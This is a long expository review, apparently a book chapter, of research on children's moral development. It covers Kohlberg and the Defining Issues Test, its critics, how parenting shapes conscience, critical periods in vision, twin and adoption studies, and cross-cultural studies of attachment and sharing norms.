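Scoring interviews takes a lot of work, and people often can't explain how they reach a judgment. James Rest developed a questionnaire in the 1970s that avoids both problems. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, describe how this Defining Issues Test works. People read six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and rate 72 short questions for how much each matters to the decision. For every dilemma they then rank the four most important. One question asks whether a community's laws will be upheld, and another whether it's only natural for a loving husband to steal. A person who gives the most weight to questions about fair laws and shared ideals gets a high score. (Researchers have since given the test to language models.)

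Postconventional thinking shows up much more often on the Defining Issues Test than in interviews, because people only have to recognise a good consideration rather than produce one. Rest and colleagues replaced Kohlberg's six stages with three overlapping patterns of thought, based on personal interests, maintaining norms and postconventional ideals. People use all three, in proportions that shift as they develop.

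Education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores in samples ranging from junior high school students to people with doctorates. Students' scores rise by about 0.8 standard deviations between the first and last years of college, a large effect. Education may deepen moral thought, or educated people may recognise the arguments that educated people respect. Nicholas Emler and his colleagues found in 1983 that conservative and moderate students could raise their scores by answering as a radical would, and concluded that the test largely measures politics. Rest and colleagues reply that scores still predict the expected outcomes when political attitudes and verbal ability are taken into account.

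### Care, convention and intuition

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, objected that he had built his scale from interviews with boys. In *In a Different Voice* (1982) she compared two 11-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake treated the Heinz dilemma as a conflict between life and property and chose life. Amy worried that if Heinz went to jail his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her, and thought they should talk to the druggist and find some other way to pay. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued that Amy was reasoning from care and relationships, and that measuring this on a scale of justice made it look immature.

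Later studies did not support the claim that the scale gives women lower scores. Rest and colleagues report that sex explains less than half a percent of the variation in Defining Issues Test scores. Most people use both care and justice reasoning. In 2000, Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the results of over a hundred studies and found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men did (by 0.28 standard deviations) and justice reasoning slightly less (by 0.19).

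Gilligan's criticism of what the scale leaves out holds up much better. Rest and colleagues concede that Kohlberg's theory works best for macromorality, their term for laws, institutions and dealings among strangers. It explains less about loyalty, kindness and keeping one's word to a friend, which make up most of a child's moral life.

Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, raised a problem with Kohlberg's account of the first stage of moral development. He and his colleagues asked young children whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. By age three or four, many children said that hitting would still be wrong but breaking a dress code would be fine. A child at Kohlberg's first stage shouldn't be able to make that distinction, because at that stage wrong means whatever authorities forbid. The discrepancy may arise partly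 because Kohlberg's interviews required children to defend their judgments, which is harder than making them, and so made young children look more deferential than they are.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) in turn challenge Turiel's distinction in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They accept that earlier studies consistently found that people treat harmful acts as serious, wrong everywhere, and wrong even if an authority permits them. But nearly all of those studies used simple playground offences. When Kelly and colleagues asked adults about cases such as whipping a sailor, many judged the same harm differently if it had happened centuries ago or if someone in authority had approved it.

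Being able to tell moral rules from conventional ones also doesn't show that a person cares about morality. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to make the distinction, which suggested that they lacked some basic moral knowledge. Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues retested the idea in 2012 with 109 prison inmates. They told each inmate that half the listed acts would be wrong even without a rule against them, so that inmates couldn't make a good impression by calling everything wrong. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as those with lower scores. At least some people who show little guilt therefore seem to know which acts are wrong.

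Jonathan Haidt doubted that reasoning produces most moral judgments. In 1993 he and his colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dead dog. Students at elite universities usually called these matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral wrongs, and their feelings predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. In 2001 Haidt proposed that a moral judgment usually begins as a quick intuition, and that people then look for reasons to justify it to others. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin describe how the field moved from theories built on people's justifications to theories that treat justifications as nearly irrelevant.

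That probably goes too far. Some of Haidt's critics found that participants didn't believe the supposedly harmless acts were harmless. Reasoning also changes intuitions over time, as when someone thinks hard about farm animals and later finds meat disgusting. But a three-year-old's certainty that hitting is wrong fits Haidt's theory much better than Kohlberg's. Haidt's theory also makes the origin of those early intuitions more important than the arguments a child learns later.

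### From judgment to conduct

Kohlberg expected conduct to become more consistent at higher stages, though he never claimed that good reasoning guarantees good behaviour. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and found that moral reasoning and behaviour were related, but not consistently. For instance, students who joined the Berkeley Free Speech Movement in 1964 reasoned at higher stages than similar students who stayed out, but researchers didn't find this difference in some other protests. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour had a statistically significant link with test scores. That many significant results are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the count doesn't show how strong the link is.

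In 2006, Geert Jan Stams and his colleagues combined 50 studies of young offenders and found that the offenders scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation below other young people on moral judgment. The gap was bigger among those in custody, but life in custody may itself encourage a boy to think mainly about punishment and deals. Blasi thought that whether people act morally also depends on how much they need their actions to match their judgments. Stage theories do little to explain where that need comes from.

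### How a rule becomes the child's own

Parents begin to teach self-restraint long before a child can discuss the Heinz dilemma. Martin Hoffman, an American psychologist, divided parents' discipline into three kinds. A parent can threaten, punish or use force; turn cold until the child behaves; or explain what the child has done to someone else ("He's crying because he spent all morning on that tower"). Hoffman called this last method induction.

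He argued that induction works by directing a feeling the child already has. The explanation draws attention to the victim's distress, which arouses empathy, and makes clear that the child caused it, which turns the empathy into guilt. The parent needs to sound serious enough that the child listens, but not so frightening that the child thinks about the parent instead of the victim. After many such episodes, the child remembers the message better than who delivered it and comes to experience the rule as their own, whereas a child who has only been punished has learned a reason to avoid being caught.

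Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein tested this with seventh graders in 1967. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers relied on explanation rather than force tended to show more guilt and consideration for others. The researchers found few such links among working-class children. The influence could also run the other way, since a considerate child is easier to reason with and a defiant one may drive even a patient parent to shout.

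Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, addressed part of this problem by following families from infancy. She also watched what children did instead of relying on what they said. Her team left young children alone with toys their mothers had forbidden, gave them games they could win only by cheating, and led them to believe they had broken something precious. These tests measure whether a child cares much more directly than an interview does.

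Kochanska's main idea was that children adopt a parent's rules more willingly within a mutually responsive orientation, her term for a relationship in which parent and child are attentive to each other and enjoy being together. *Assessing the parent–infant relationship* describes how her group measures it. Trained observers watch up to two hours of ordinary activity, such as a snack, a bath or opening a gift, and rate the pair on 17 items covering routines, communication, cooperation and mood. In the studies that *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development* reviews, mothers who were more responsive in their baby's first year or so had toddlers who showed more empathy at 18 to 22 months. The review also proposes that the hormone oxytocin helps produce this effect, but that is an inference from other research.

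Temperament affects which kind of parenting matters for conscience. In Kochanska's studies from the 1990s, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers, who became anxious at even a mild rebuke. It made little difference to fearless toddlers. A secure or responsive relationship with their mother was the better predictor for them, because it gave them a reason to cooperate that didn't depend on fear.

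These effects are modest, with correlations between early parenting and later conscience mostly between about 0.2 and 0.4. Parenting therefore accounts for roughly 4 to 16 percent of the differences in conscience among children. Even that may overstate its influence, because parents also pass on their genes. A warm, patient mother may have a considerate child partly because the child inherited her disposition, and following the family for years doesn't rule this out.

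Twin studies make the worry serious. In 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin analysed parents' ratings of kind and helpful behaviour in more than 9,000 pairs of twins. At age two, the environment that twins share accounted for nearly half of the variation among children. By age seven, it accounted for about 3 percent, and genes for about 61 percent. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that a family's general warmth has little lasting influence. But the method counts some effects of parenting as genetic. If a fearless child and a fearful child respond differently to the same mother, as Kochanska found, the method attributes much of that difference to their genes, even though it also depends on how she treats them.

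Adoptive parents offer a better test, since they usually share no more genes with the child than strangers do. In a 2016 study of 561 adopted children, Luke Hyde and his colleagues looked for early callous-unemotional behaviour. Children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed more of this behaviour at 27 months. The inherited risk made much less difference when the adoptive mother had given the child a lot of praise and encouragement at 18 months. An affectionate toddler probably attracts more praise, so some of the influence may still have run from child to mother.

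## Critical periods and the environment that development expects, 1960s to 1990s

Hyde's team measured how much adoptive mothers praised their children at 18 months. Researchers can't tell from a single measurement whether praise at eight years would have done as much good or come too late. To find out, they would have to withhold the same experience at several ages and see which losses lasted. Nobody would do that to children to study conscience, but David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel withheld visual experience from kittens and monkeys, starting in the early 1960s. Most later claims about critical periods are based on their work.

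### One closed eye

Children born with cataracts often see poorly for life, even after surgeons remove the cataracts, but adults who have had cataracts for many years see normally after the same operation. Wiesel (1981) writes in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that the children's lasting poor vision helped shape the experiments.

Hubel and Wiesel stitched one eyelid shut in young kittens, which let light through but blocked shapes. After three months the kittens were blind in that eye. This was because most cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

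The researchers then closed one eye in monkeys of different ages and later recorded from cells in the cortex.

| Age at closure | Time closed | Effect on cells in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | The great majority responded only to the open eye |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | The open eye dominated strongly, but less completely |
| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate shift toward the open eye |
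| 6 years (adult) | 18 months | No obvious change |

The adult's eye stayed shut more than four times as long as the eye of the monkey deprived at 10 weeks, so a shorter closure can't explain why the adult escaped damage. Closing an eye for a few days was enough to do damage in the first six weeks of life, but it took months in the second year.

The damage also lasted. One monkey had an eye shut for only nine days, starting at three weeks old, and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained the use of the eye, but that eye's sight was at best half as sharp as the other's, and most of the cells still didn't respond to it. The researchers could undo the effect by opening the closed eye and shutting the good one, if they did so early. When they did this at three or six weeks, the cortex switched almost entirely to the newly opened eye, but at one year it didn't switch at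 all.

Closing both of a kitten's eyes did less harm to the cortex than closing one. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that when kittens had both eyes closed from birth, more than half of their cortical cells still responded to both eyes. A closed eye therefore seems to lose cortical cells partly because the open eye takes them over.

Wiesel estimated that the human period of vulnerability lasts up to five or ten years, with the greatest danger in the first year. Other researchers have found critical or sensitive periods in many animals. *Autism*, a 2011 review, lists imprinting in young birds, learning courtship song, locating sounds, and unlearning fear. During a sensitive period, experience changes the brain more than it does before or after. *Epigenetic regulation of brain development, plasticity, and response to early-life stress* uses "critical"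 only for periods after which an animal can no longer fully make up what it missed.

### How the window opens and closes

On the standard account, the window opens when a certain type of inhibitory cell matures. These cells quiet their neighbours with a chemical called GABA. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes two kinds of evidence for this. Benzodiazepines, sedatives that strengthen the effect of GABA, make the window open early. Deleting a gene that animals need to make enough GABA can delay the opening indefinitely.

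Several molecular "brakes" later limit how much the cortex can change. One is a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around the inhibitory cells, and another is a receptor that responds to substances in the insulation of nerve fibres. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* reports that lifting these brakes, for example by dissolving the mesh with an enzyme, can make the adult visual cortex changeable again. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and her colleagues used the same enzyme in the amygdala of adult rodents. Training could then erase fears that the animals learned after the treatment, which is normally possible only in very young ones. So at least one kind of emotional learning has a critical period, and it can be reopened in adulthood.

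When a critical period ends depends on experience as well as age. Kittens normally stop being vulnerable to the closing of one eye after three or four months, but kittens raised in the dark were still highly vulnerable at up to 10 months.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that a critical period has an end but no beginning, because the cortex learns from the start and inhibition makes the results last. Earlier researchers had found that closing an eye in the first week or so after a mouse or kitten opens its eyes doesn't shift the balance between the two eyes, and concluded that vision didn't matter yet. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that closing the stronger eye that week impairs the weaker one, even though the weaker eye is open. The balance stays the same, so the usual measure doesn't detect the damage. They also think that only some connections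 become fixed, while the rest of the cortex keeps learning for life. Their argument seems a reasonable correction for vision, and it doesn't challenge the permanence of early losses.

*Brain Development, V* describes owls raised wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The owls learned to shift their sense of where sounds came from to match. They could make this adjustment only until they were 70 to 200 days old, depending on their surroundings, but could return to normal much later, in some conditions throughout life. Recovering the arrangement that is usual for the species may be easier than learning an unusual one. That would fit the recovery of Harlow's isolated monkeys, though hearing in owls is very different from play in monkeys.

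### Expected experience and individual experience

The term "critical period" describes when an experience matters, but doesn't explain why a brain's development would depend so much on it. Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987) proposed in *Experience and Brain Development* that brains store two kinds of information in different ways.

Experience-expectant development uses experiences that every member of a species has had throughout its evolution, such as seeing light, edges and movement. Genes don't have to specify the visual system in full, because experience supplies the rest. The brain makes more connections in advance than it will keep, and experience determines which survive. This produces a better visual system than genes alone could, but it causes lasting damage if the expected experience never comes.

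Through experience-dependent development, the brain stores information particular to one life, such as where the food is or what the neighbours are called. It can't prepare for these facts on a schedule, so it forms new connections when it encounters them, at any age. Much of the evidence came from rats. Rats raised in groups, in large cages full of toys that the researchers changed daily, had 20 to 25 percent more connections per cell in part of the visual cortex than rats raised alone in bare cages. Adult rats' brains also responded to richer cages. But rats kept in small cages inside the richer ones, where they could see the toys but not touch them, gained little.

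A caregiver belongs partly to each kind of experience. Human infants have always needed someone to feed and carry them, and Bowlby thought they were born with ways of keeping that person close. Greenough and colleagues suspected that infants bring about some of the experience they need, for instance by smiling at adults, who then talk to them. All this suggests that infants are born expecting a caregiver, though they have to learn the voice and temper of the one they get. Still, most of Greenough's evidence came from studies of vision, and he and his colleagues warned that other brain systems might work differently. It is a good guess that infants evolved to expect a caregiver, but there is much less support for the claim that connections in their brains develop in expectation of one.

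Most moral teaching looks experience-dependent. Greenough and colleagues put the social system and the roles of particular people in that category, and rules about debts, funerals or who may marry whom surely belong there too. A person who moves abroad at 40 can learn a new set. But moral development may also rely on some experiences that development expects. Nearly every child who survives infancy has been comforted, has heard other people cry, and has hurt someone who objected. If caring about others depends on encounters like these, missing them might do lasting harm, even though a child who missed many rules could learn them later. This is a hypothesis, and the eye experiments do not directly support it.

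### Scarr, Baumrind and the good enough home

If development relies mainly on experiences that almost every home supplies, differences between ordinary homes shouldn't matter much. Sandra Scarr, an American psychologist, drew this conclusion in her presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development, published in 1992. She argued that children have evolved to develop normally in any environment within the species' usual range, often called the average expectable environment. In her view, ordinary, "good enough" parents therefore do about as well by their children as exceptional ones.

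Scarr still had to explain why children of warm, bookish parents so often turn out warm and bookish. In 1983 she and Kathleen McCartney had proposed that genes shape the experiences a child gets. Parents who like reading pass on their genes and fill the house with books. A cheerful baby draws more smiles than a fretful one. Older children choose their own friends and pastimes, so their surroundings come to suit their inclinations. Genes could then explain much of what looks like the effect of upbringing.

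She thought children need an affectionate person to act as a parent, and she expected children in places like the old orphanages to be seriously harmed.

Diana Baumrind, a Berkeley psychologist who had spent decades studying differences among ordinary parents, replied to Scarr in 1993 that the average expectable environment is not good enough. According to the New York Times, she and others found that children generally do better, socially and at school, when parents are involved and responsive and expect a lot but respect the child's autonomy. Children of permissive or controlling parents do less well. Baumrind also argued that a highly heritable trait can still respond to a change in upbringing, and that parents who come to believe they have little influence may make less effort. Another critic, Jacquelyne Faye Jackson, worried about what Scarr's theory would mean for programmes that helped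 African American children.

Baumrind's last objections are sound, but her own studies had the weakness Scarr pointed to, because they compared parents with their biological children. Baumrind kept her view of what parents owe, and *The Ethics of Parenting* (Thompson and Baumrind, 2020) counts the growth of a child's character among parents' responsibilities.

### What twin and adoption studies measure

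Scarr relied on behaviour genetics, which estimates how much of the variation among people goes with genes and how much with the home. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If both kinds share their home to the same degree, the part of the variation due to the shared home is

$$c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}$$

where *r* is the correlation between twins on some trait, for fraternal (DZ) and identical (MZ) pairs. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.30. The shared home then accounts for 10 percent of the variation and genes for 40 percent. The other half comes from measurement error and from experiences that twins don't share. Adoption gives a more direct check, because two unrelated children in one family can resemble each other only through the home, unless the agency matched them.

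Genes account for about half of the variation in most personality traits, and the shared home accounts for very little. Antisocial behaviour is a partial exception. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies in 2002 and attributed 41 percent of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes and 16 percent to the shared environment.

Callousness seems to depend less on the home than bad behaviour does. In 2005 Essi Viding and her colleagues studied seven-year-old twins using teachers' ratings. The shared environment accounted for about a third of the risk among antisocial children without callous-unemotional traits, but none of it among those with the traits, for whom genes accounted for about 80 percent. This counts against the idea that differences between ordinary homes explain why some children care about others and some don't. Parents may still be able to help,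 since praise mattered most for the children at inherited risk in Hyde's adoption study.

These estimates describe only the families in the sample. Severe neglect is rare among families who volunteer for twin studies, and agencies screen adoptive parents. Anything that every child in a sample gets also explains none of the differences among those children, however essential it is. If Wiesel had studied only monkeys with both eyes open, he could have attributed nearly all the variation in their eyesight to genes and never learned that a monkey needs to see shapes in infancy.

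The term "shared environment" also covers only what makes children in a family more alike. If a divorce makes one sibling bitter and the other more considerate, the effect counts as unshared. Bronfenbrenner (1994), writing with Stephen Ceci, notes that general conclusions from such studies had drawn vigorous criticism on scientific, social and ethical grounds. He and Ceci proposed that heritability depends on upbringing, because inherited abilities show up more fully where adults help children develop them.

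The Psychologist describes better evidence of family influence, from Korean children whom a queueing system assigned to American adoptive families almost at random. Children who went to better educated families became significantly better educated themselves. So ordinary homes differ in their effects, at least on schooling, which is easier to measure than traits like kindness.

Grover Whitehurst revived Scarr's idea for Brookings in 2018, pointing to preschool programmes with no lasting benefit and to children who developed normally after very poor starts. He also claimed that genes have orders of magnitude more influence than families and schools, which is hard to reconcile with Rhee and Waldman's estimates of 41 percent for genetic influence and 16 percent for shared environment.

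### The thin evidence on values

In studies of vision, researchers have withheld the same experience at different ages and measured the loss in behaviour and in single cells. For language they have had to use natural experiments. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, so they first encounter sign language when they start school or later. Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had all used American Sign Language for decades, and found that those who began after age 12 still had a weaker grasp of its grammar than those who began in infancy. The window for speech sounds is earlier. By about their first birthday, infants lose much of their ability to tell apart sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. Adults can still learn a foreign language, though usually with an accent.

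The evidence on attachment is weaker. Harlow's infant monkeys that first got surrogate mothers at 250 days became attached to them, but less strongly than the others, which suggests a sensitive period more than a critical one. In children, the best evidence comes from comparing adoptees who left Romanian orphanages before about six months of age with those who left later.

The evidence for a critical period in values is thin. A proper test would compare people who had missed the same moral experience at different ages, and would measure whether they cared about others rather than whether they knew the rules. Bowlby's study of juvenile thieves did not make that comparison, and Harlow's experiments on isolated monkeys did not measure concern for others.

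The nearest thing to a test is a 1999 study in which Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable, middle-class homes. They lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little guilt, and they reasoned about moral dilemmas at Kohlberg's lowest level. People who suffer similar damage as adults also behave badly, but they can usually still explain what they ought to do. The age of injury apparently affected what these patients learned. But the study described only two people, and they had lost brain tissue rather than missed an experience.

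Other evidence points to a later age. In 1989 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin analysed surveys that questioned the same Americans repeatedly, and found that political attitudes changed most readily between about 18 and 25. If that is a sensitive period, it comes after most of childhood. But political attitudes are only loosely connected with caring about other people, so one can change without the other.

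## What childrearing has in common across cultures, 1967 to 2026

Scarr and Baumrind disagreed about how good an ordinary home has to be, and both argued mainly from families in the United States and Europe. Few other societies put babies to sleep in rooms of their own or leave nearly all the care to one or two adults. Anything a normal childhood requires should also be found in a forager camp in the Congo and a farming village in Kenya.

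Attachment research began outside the West. In the mid-1950s Mary Ainsworth visited 26 families in villages near Kampala for up to nine months, and in 1967 she published *Infancy in Uganda*. She noticed that the mothers who could tell her most about their babies tended to have secure ones. After a second study, in Baltimore, she identified the important quality as sensitivity, which meant noticing a baby's signals, reading them correctly, and responding promptly and appropriately. Dawson (2018) writes that Ainsworth thought the idea applied everywhere. Bowlby added that babies are inclined to attach mainly to one person, usually the mother. Together these ideas suggested that babies everywhere do best with one sensitive mother.

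### Attachment in eight countries

*Cross-cultural Patterns of Attachment* (van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg, 1988), the largest comparison of its time, combined 1,990 Strange Situation results from 32 samples in eight countries. About 70 percent of Ainsworth's American babies had been secure, 20 percent avoidant and 10 percent resistant. Other researchers had emphasized samples that looked different, such as one from Bielefeld, Germany, with many avoidant babies and one from Sapporo, Japan, with many resistant ones. In the combined data, secure was the most common category in every country and in 31 of the 32 samples. Babies in Tokyo looked more like some American samples than like those in Sapporo.

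The best-known result is that variation within countries was nearly one and a half times the variation between them, largely because there were four times as many samples as countries. The measure adds up how far groups depart from the average, so more groups produce a larger total. Chance alone would have produced about 48 within countries and 14 between them. Subtracting these from the actual totals of 146 and 102 leaves the two about equal. Culture may therefore matter as much as whatever differs among families in one country. Those differences probably include money and stress, since insecure babies were rare in an American sample of mostly professional families and common in samples of poor ones.

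Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg pointed out that they had no data from Africa or South America. They also warned that results from the Strange Situation alone couldn't show that most babies everywhere are secure.

Israeli kibbutzim provided a more informative comparison. *Bonding as a Positive Youth Development Construct* describes a study in which only 37 percent of communally raised babies were securely attached and half were resistant. In 1994 Abraham Sagi and his colleagues isolated the effect of the nights by comparing kibbutz babies who slept at home with others who slept in a children's house, where a watchwoman was on duty. About 80 percent of the babies who slept at home were securely attached, compared with 48 percent in the children's house. Both groups received similar care during the day, so the difference probably arose because a baby who cried at night in the children's house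 had to wait for someone it barely knew.

*Universality and Normativity of the Attachment Theory* summarises a later review by van IJzendoorn and Sagi. They found strong support for the claim that babies everywhere become attached, and fairly strong support for the claim that most are securely attached. They found less support for the claims that sensitive care produces security and that secure babies grow into more competent children. Tracing values back to attachment depends on that last claim or a similar one.

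### Shared care

In many societies, mothers share much of a baby's care with other people. Edward Tronick and his colleagues reported in 1987 that four-month-old babies among the Efe, foragers in the forests of the eastern Congo, spent about 60 percent of their time with people other than their mothers. Among the Aka, another forager people of the region, Courtney Meehan and Sean Hawks found that other caregivers, including children, were about as quick as mothers to reach a crying baby and as effective at soothing it.

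Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel (2023), in *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers*, followed 18 BaYaka children under five for 12 hours each. People other than the mother provided 40 to 50 percent of the care. Somebody almost always comforted a crying child quickly, and nobody scolded one for crying. According to a team member's account in the magazine SAPIENS, a BaYaka child has on average 14 people within arm's reach in the course of a day, but a few do most of the caring, and they typically give that child most of their attention.

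Anthropologists have often contrasted these forest peoples with foragers of southern Africa, whose close contact between mother and baby Bowlby cited in support of his theory. Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, checked the contrast by using the same method in both regions, recording what happened to 40 children under five in 30-second intervals for more than 500 hours. Mothers held their children in 16 percent of the intervals among the !Xun of Namibia and 17 percent among the Baka of Cameroon. Other people held them in 9 percent among the !Xun and 15 percent among the Baka. So Baka children got extra help from others on top of their mothers' care. The researchers studied only one village in each country and collected the data 19 years apart. By the time they were nearly five, children in both villages were spending around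 60 percent of the day in mixed-age groups of children, without adults.

These children, like the bonnet macaque infants that turned to other adults, are evidence against the idea that a baby needs one particular person at all hours.

### Whether sensitivity is a Western standard

Robert LeVine, an American anthropologist who studied Gusii farmers in Kenya, found that mothers responded when a baby cried but barely looked at or spoke to it, even while nursing. Heidi Keller, a German psychologist, has made a similar case based on the Nso of Cameroon. Both object that the usual standard of sensitivity comes from the Western middle class. It is based on the view that a baby is an individual whose wishes deserve a response, while parents in many farming communities want an obedient, respectful child who causes the group no trouble. A psychologist who scores these parents on smiles and conversation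 will rate them poorly, though they may be very good at raising the kind of child they want.

Alejandrina Cristia and her colleagues estimated that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, people spend less than a minute per daylight hour talking to any one child under four. Tsimane children learn to speak anyway. In a Mayan village in Mexico where adults also speak little to babies, Marisa Casillas and her colleagues found that children reached early speech milestones at about the usual ages. These children overhear plenty of talk, so the studies show only that babies can learn to speak when little of it is directed at them.

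Mesman, Minter and colleagues (2017) gave the attachment researchers' fullest reply in *Universality Without Uniformity*. They found nothing about smiling, talking or face-to-face play in Ainsworth's description of a highly sensitive mother; later researchers had added those. Ainsworth described a mother who works out what her baby needs and provides it, which people can do in silence. In one of the group's videos, from an Agta community in the Philippines, a baby on her aunt's lap twists round to look at some passing children, and the aunt turns her to face them without a word or a glance. In another, from a BaYaka camp, a three-year-old boy takes his frightened baby niece into his arms, and she stops crying.

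Mesman and colleagues also cite a study of 26 cultural groups in 15 countries, in which mothers' descriptions of an ideal mother largely matched the experts' description of a sensitive one. They argue that mothers remain special even where many people help with childcare. Babies in these communities nearly always sleep beside their mothers, and other caregivers often return a baby who can't be consoled to its mother.

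The reply is effective against the charge that quiet parents are insensitive, but it gives weaker support to the claim that sensitivity is universal. Mesman and colleagues say they chose the videos as illustrations, and the BaYaka footage totals only 30 minutes, so it can't show how often such things happen. Their definition is also very broad. If sensitivity means meeting a baby's needs in whatever way is customary, it will be found wherever babies survive. In 2018, Keller and eight colleagues published a response in which they called universal sensitivity a myth.

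Both sides agree that adults respond when babies cry. Mesman and colleagues know of no ethnography of ordinary infant care in which adults fail to respond to a baby's distress, and the Gusii mothers LeVine studied responded to it too. The two sides disagree about everything beyond that, and very little of the evidence concerns whether the babies later cared about other people.

### Fairness in seven societies

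Snarey's review compared how people in 27 countries justify moral judgments, while games played for sweets show what a child will give up.

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided treats between two children of similar age, and one of them accepted or rejected the division. If that child rejected it, neither got anything. Some divisions were equal. The unequal ones gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four for some pairs, and the reverse for the rest.

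In all seven societies, children came to refuse offers that gave them less than the other child. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by about ten in a Maya village in Mexico. Children refused offers that gave them more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they began several years later, toward the end of childhood. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on their own ideas of fairness. Blake and colleagues add that children elsewhere may start refusing such offers as teenagers or adults.

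The game shows that children in different places learn different rules about equality, but it reveals little about who is kinder. The second result is not a measure of concern for others, because a child who turns down four treats also takes away the other child's one. A kind child might well accept the unequal offer, since both children are then better off. Refusing to get less than the other child can be plain spite.

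### When children start to follow local norms

Bailey House and colleagues have used a more direct test, in which a child either keeps two rewards or keeps one and gives one away. In 2013 they reported results for 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies. In all six, children became less generous as they approached middle childhood, and then their choices moved toward those of the adults around them.

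House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, then studied eight societies to find out why sharing differed between them. How much adults shared depended on what other people in their society judged to be right. Children's readiness to follow a norm that was new to them developed in much the same way in every society. It grew in middle childhood, just as their sharing began to differ between societies. The likely explanation is that children everywhere develop the same capacity to learn norms but grow up around different ones. Across this research, differences between societies start to widen at about ages 7 to 10.

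ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019) calls this a shared window. If this is a window, the studies show when it opens but not whether it closes. Children also know a norm before they reliably act on it. In one German study, children aged six to nine shared more when an adult told them to share as they thought they should than when they could share as they wished.

Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, ran the sharing game in two Congolese villages where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. They expected children to learn how to share with their own group before learning how to share with the other. They found no such difference, and concluded that children learn both norms in middle childhood.

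The data hardly support a specific age at which children finish learning. The estimates averaged between 11 and 13, with intervals running from about 5 to 20. The model's estimates were 42 percent for sharing before any socialisation and 36 to 45 percent for adult sharing, so there was almost no change whose timing could be measured. BaYaka adults gave away a sweet only about 40 percent of the time, although among the BaYaka anyone who has food owes a share to whoever asks. An anonymous choice about sweets may not make people think of that obligation, and the same concern applies to the other sharing studies.

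The interviews are more useful. When the researchers asked adults how they had learned to share within their own group, 63 percent of the Bandongo remembered someone telling them how. Only 13 percent of the BaYaka did, while 77 percent said they had watched and copied. People probably remember being taught as children better than they remember picking up a habit. Still, a strong norm of sharing evidently doesn't need much explicit teaching.

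*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes an experiment that bears more directly on concern for others. A mentoring programme in middle childhood made children more helpful and generous than a control group, and the effect was still present two years later. A new relationship with a caring adult can therefore still change how children treat others at that age.

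### Sorting the conditions

The table sorts the conditions by how they vary across the societies that researchers have studied.

| Condition | Across cultures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Years of dependence | Present everywhere | No human baby can survive alone |
| Someone who comforts a crying baby | Present everywhere | Critics and defenders of sensitivity both report it |
| A few familiar people who do most of the care | Present everywhere | Holds even for BaYaka children, who have many helpers |
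| Adults who live by norms about sharing | Present everywhere | The norms differ, and children come to follow the local ones |
| Number of caregivers | Varies, no evident harm | Efe, Aka, BaYaka and Baka babies have many |
| Talk and face-to-face play with babies | Varies, no evident harm | Rare among the Gusii and Tsimane |
| Explicit teaching about sharing | Varies, no evident harm | Common among the Bandongo, rare among the BaYaka |
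| One caregiver who matters more than the rest | Unknown | Mothers keep a special role even where care is shared |
| Sensitivity beyond comforting a distressed baby | Unknown | The two sides define it differently |
| An age after which it's too late to learn to care | Unknown | Cross-cultural studies record when learning starts |

"No evident harm" is a weak conclusion, because researchers have checked whether Tsimane children learn to talk, but hardly anyone has compared the consciences of people raised by many caregivers with those of people raised by few. The kibbutz babies are another reason for caution, since their unusual sleeping arrangements did seem to affect them once researchers looked.

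A childrearing practice can be universal without being necessary for raising kind adults. Every child who grows up to be kind has had somebody to comfort them, but has also lost their milk teeth, which has nothing to do with kindness. Comfort might be essential to caring about others, or it might be universal for a reason unrelated to values, for instance because babies whose cries go unanswered tend to die.

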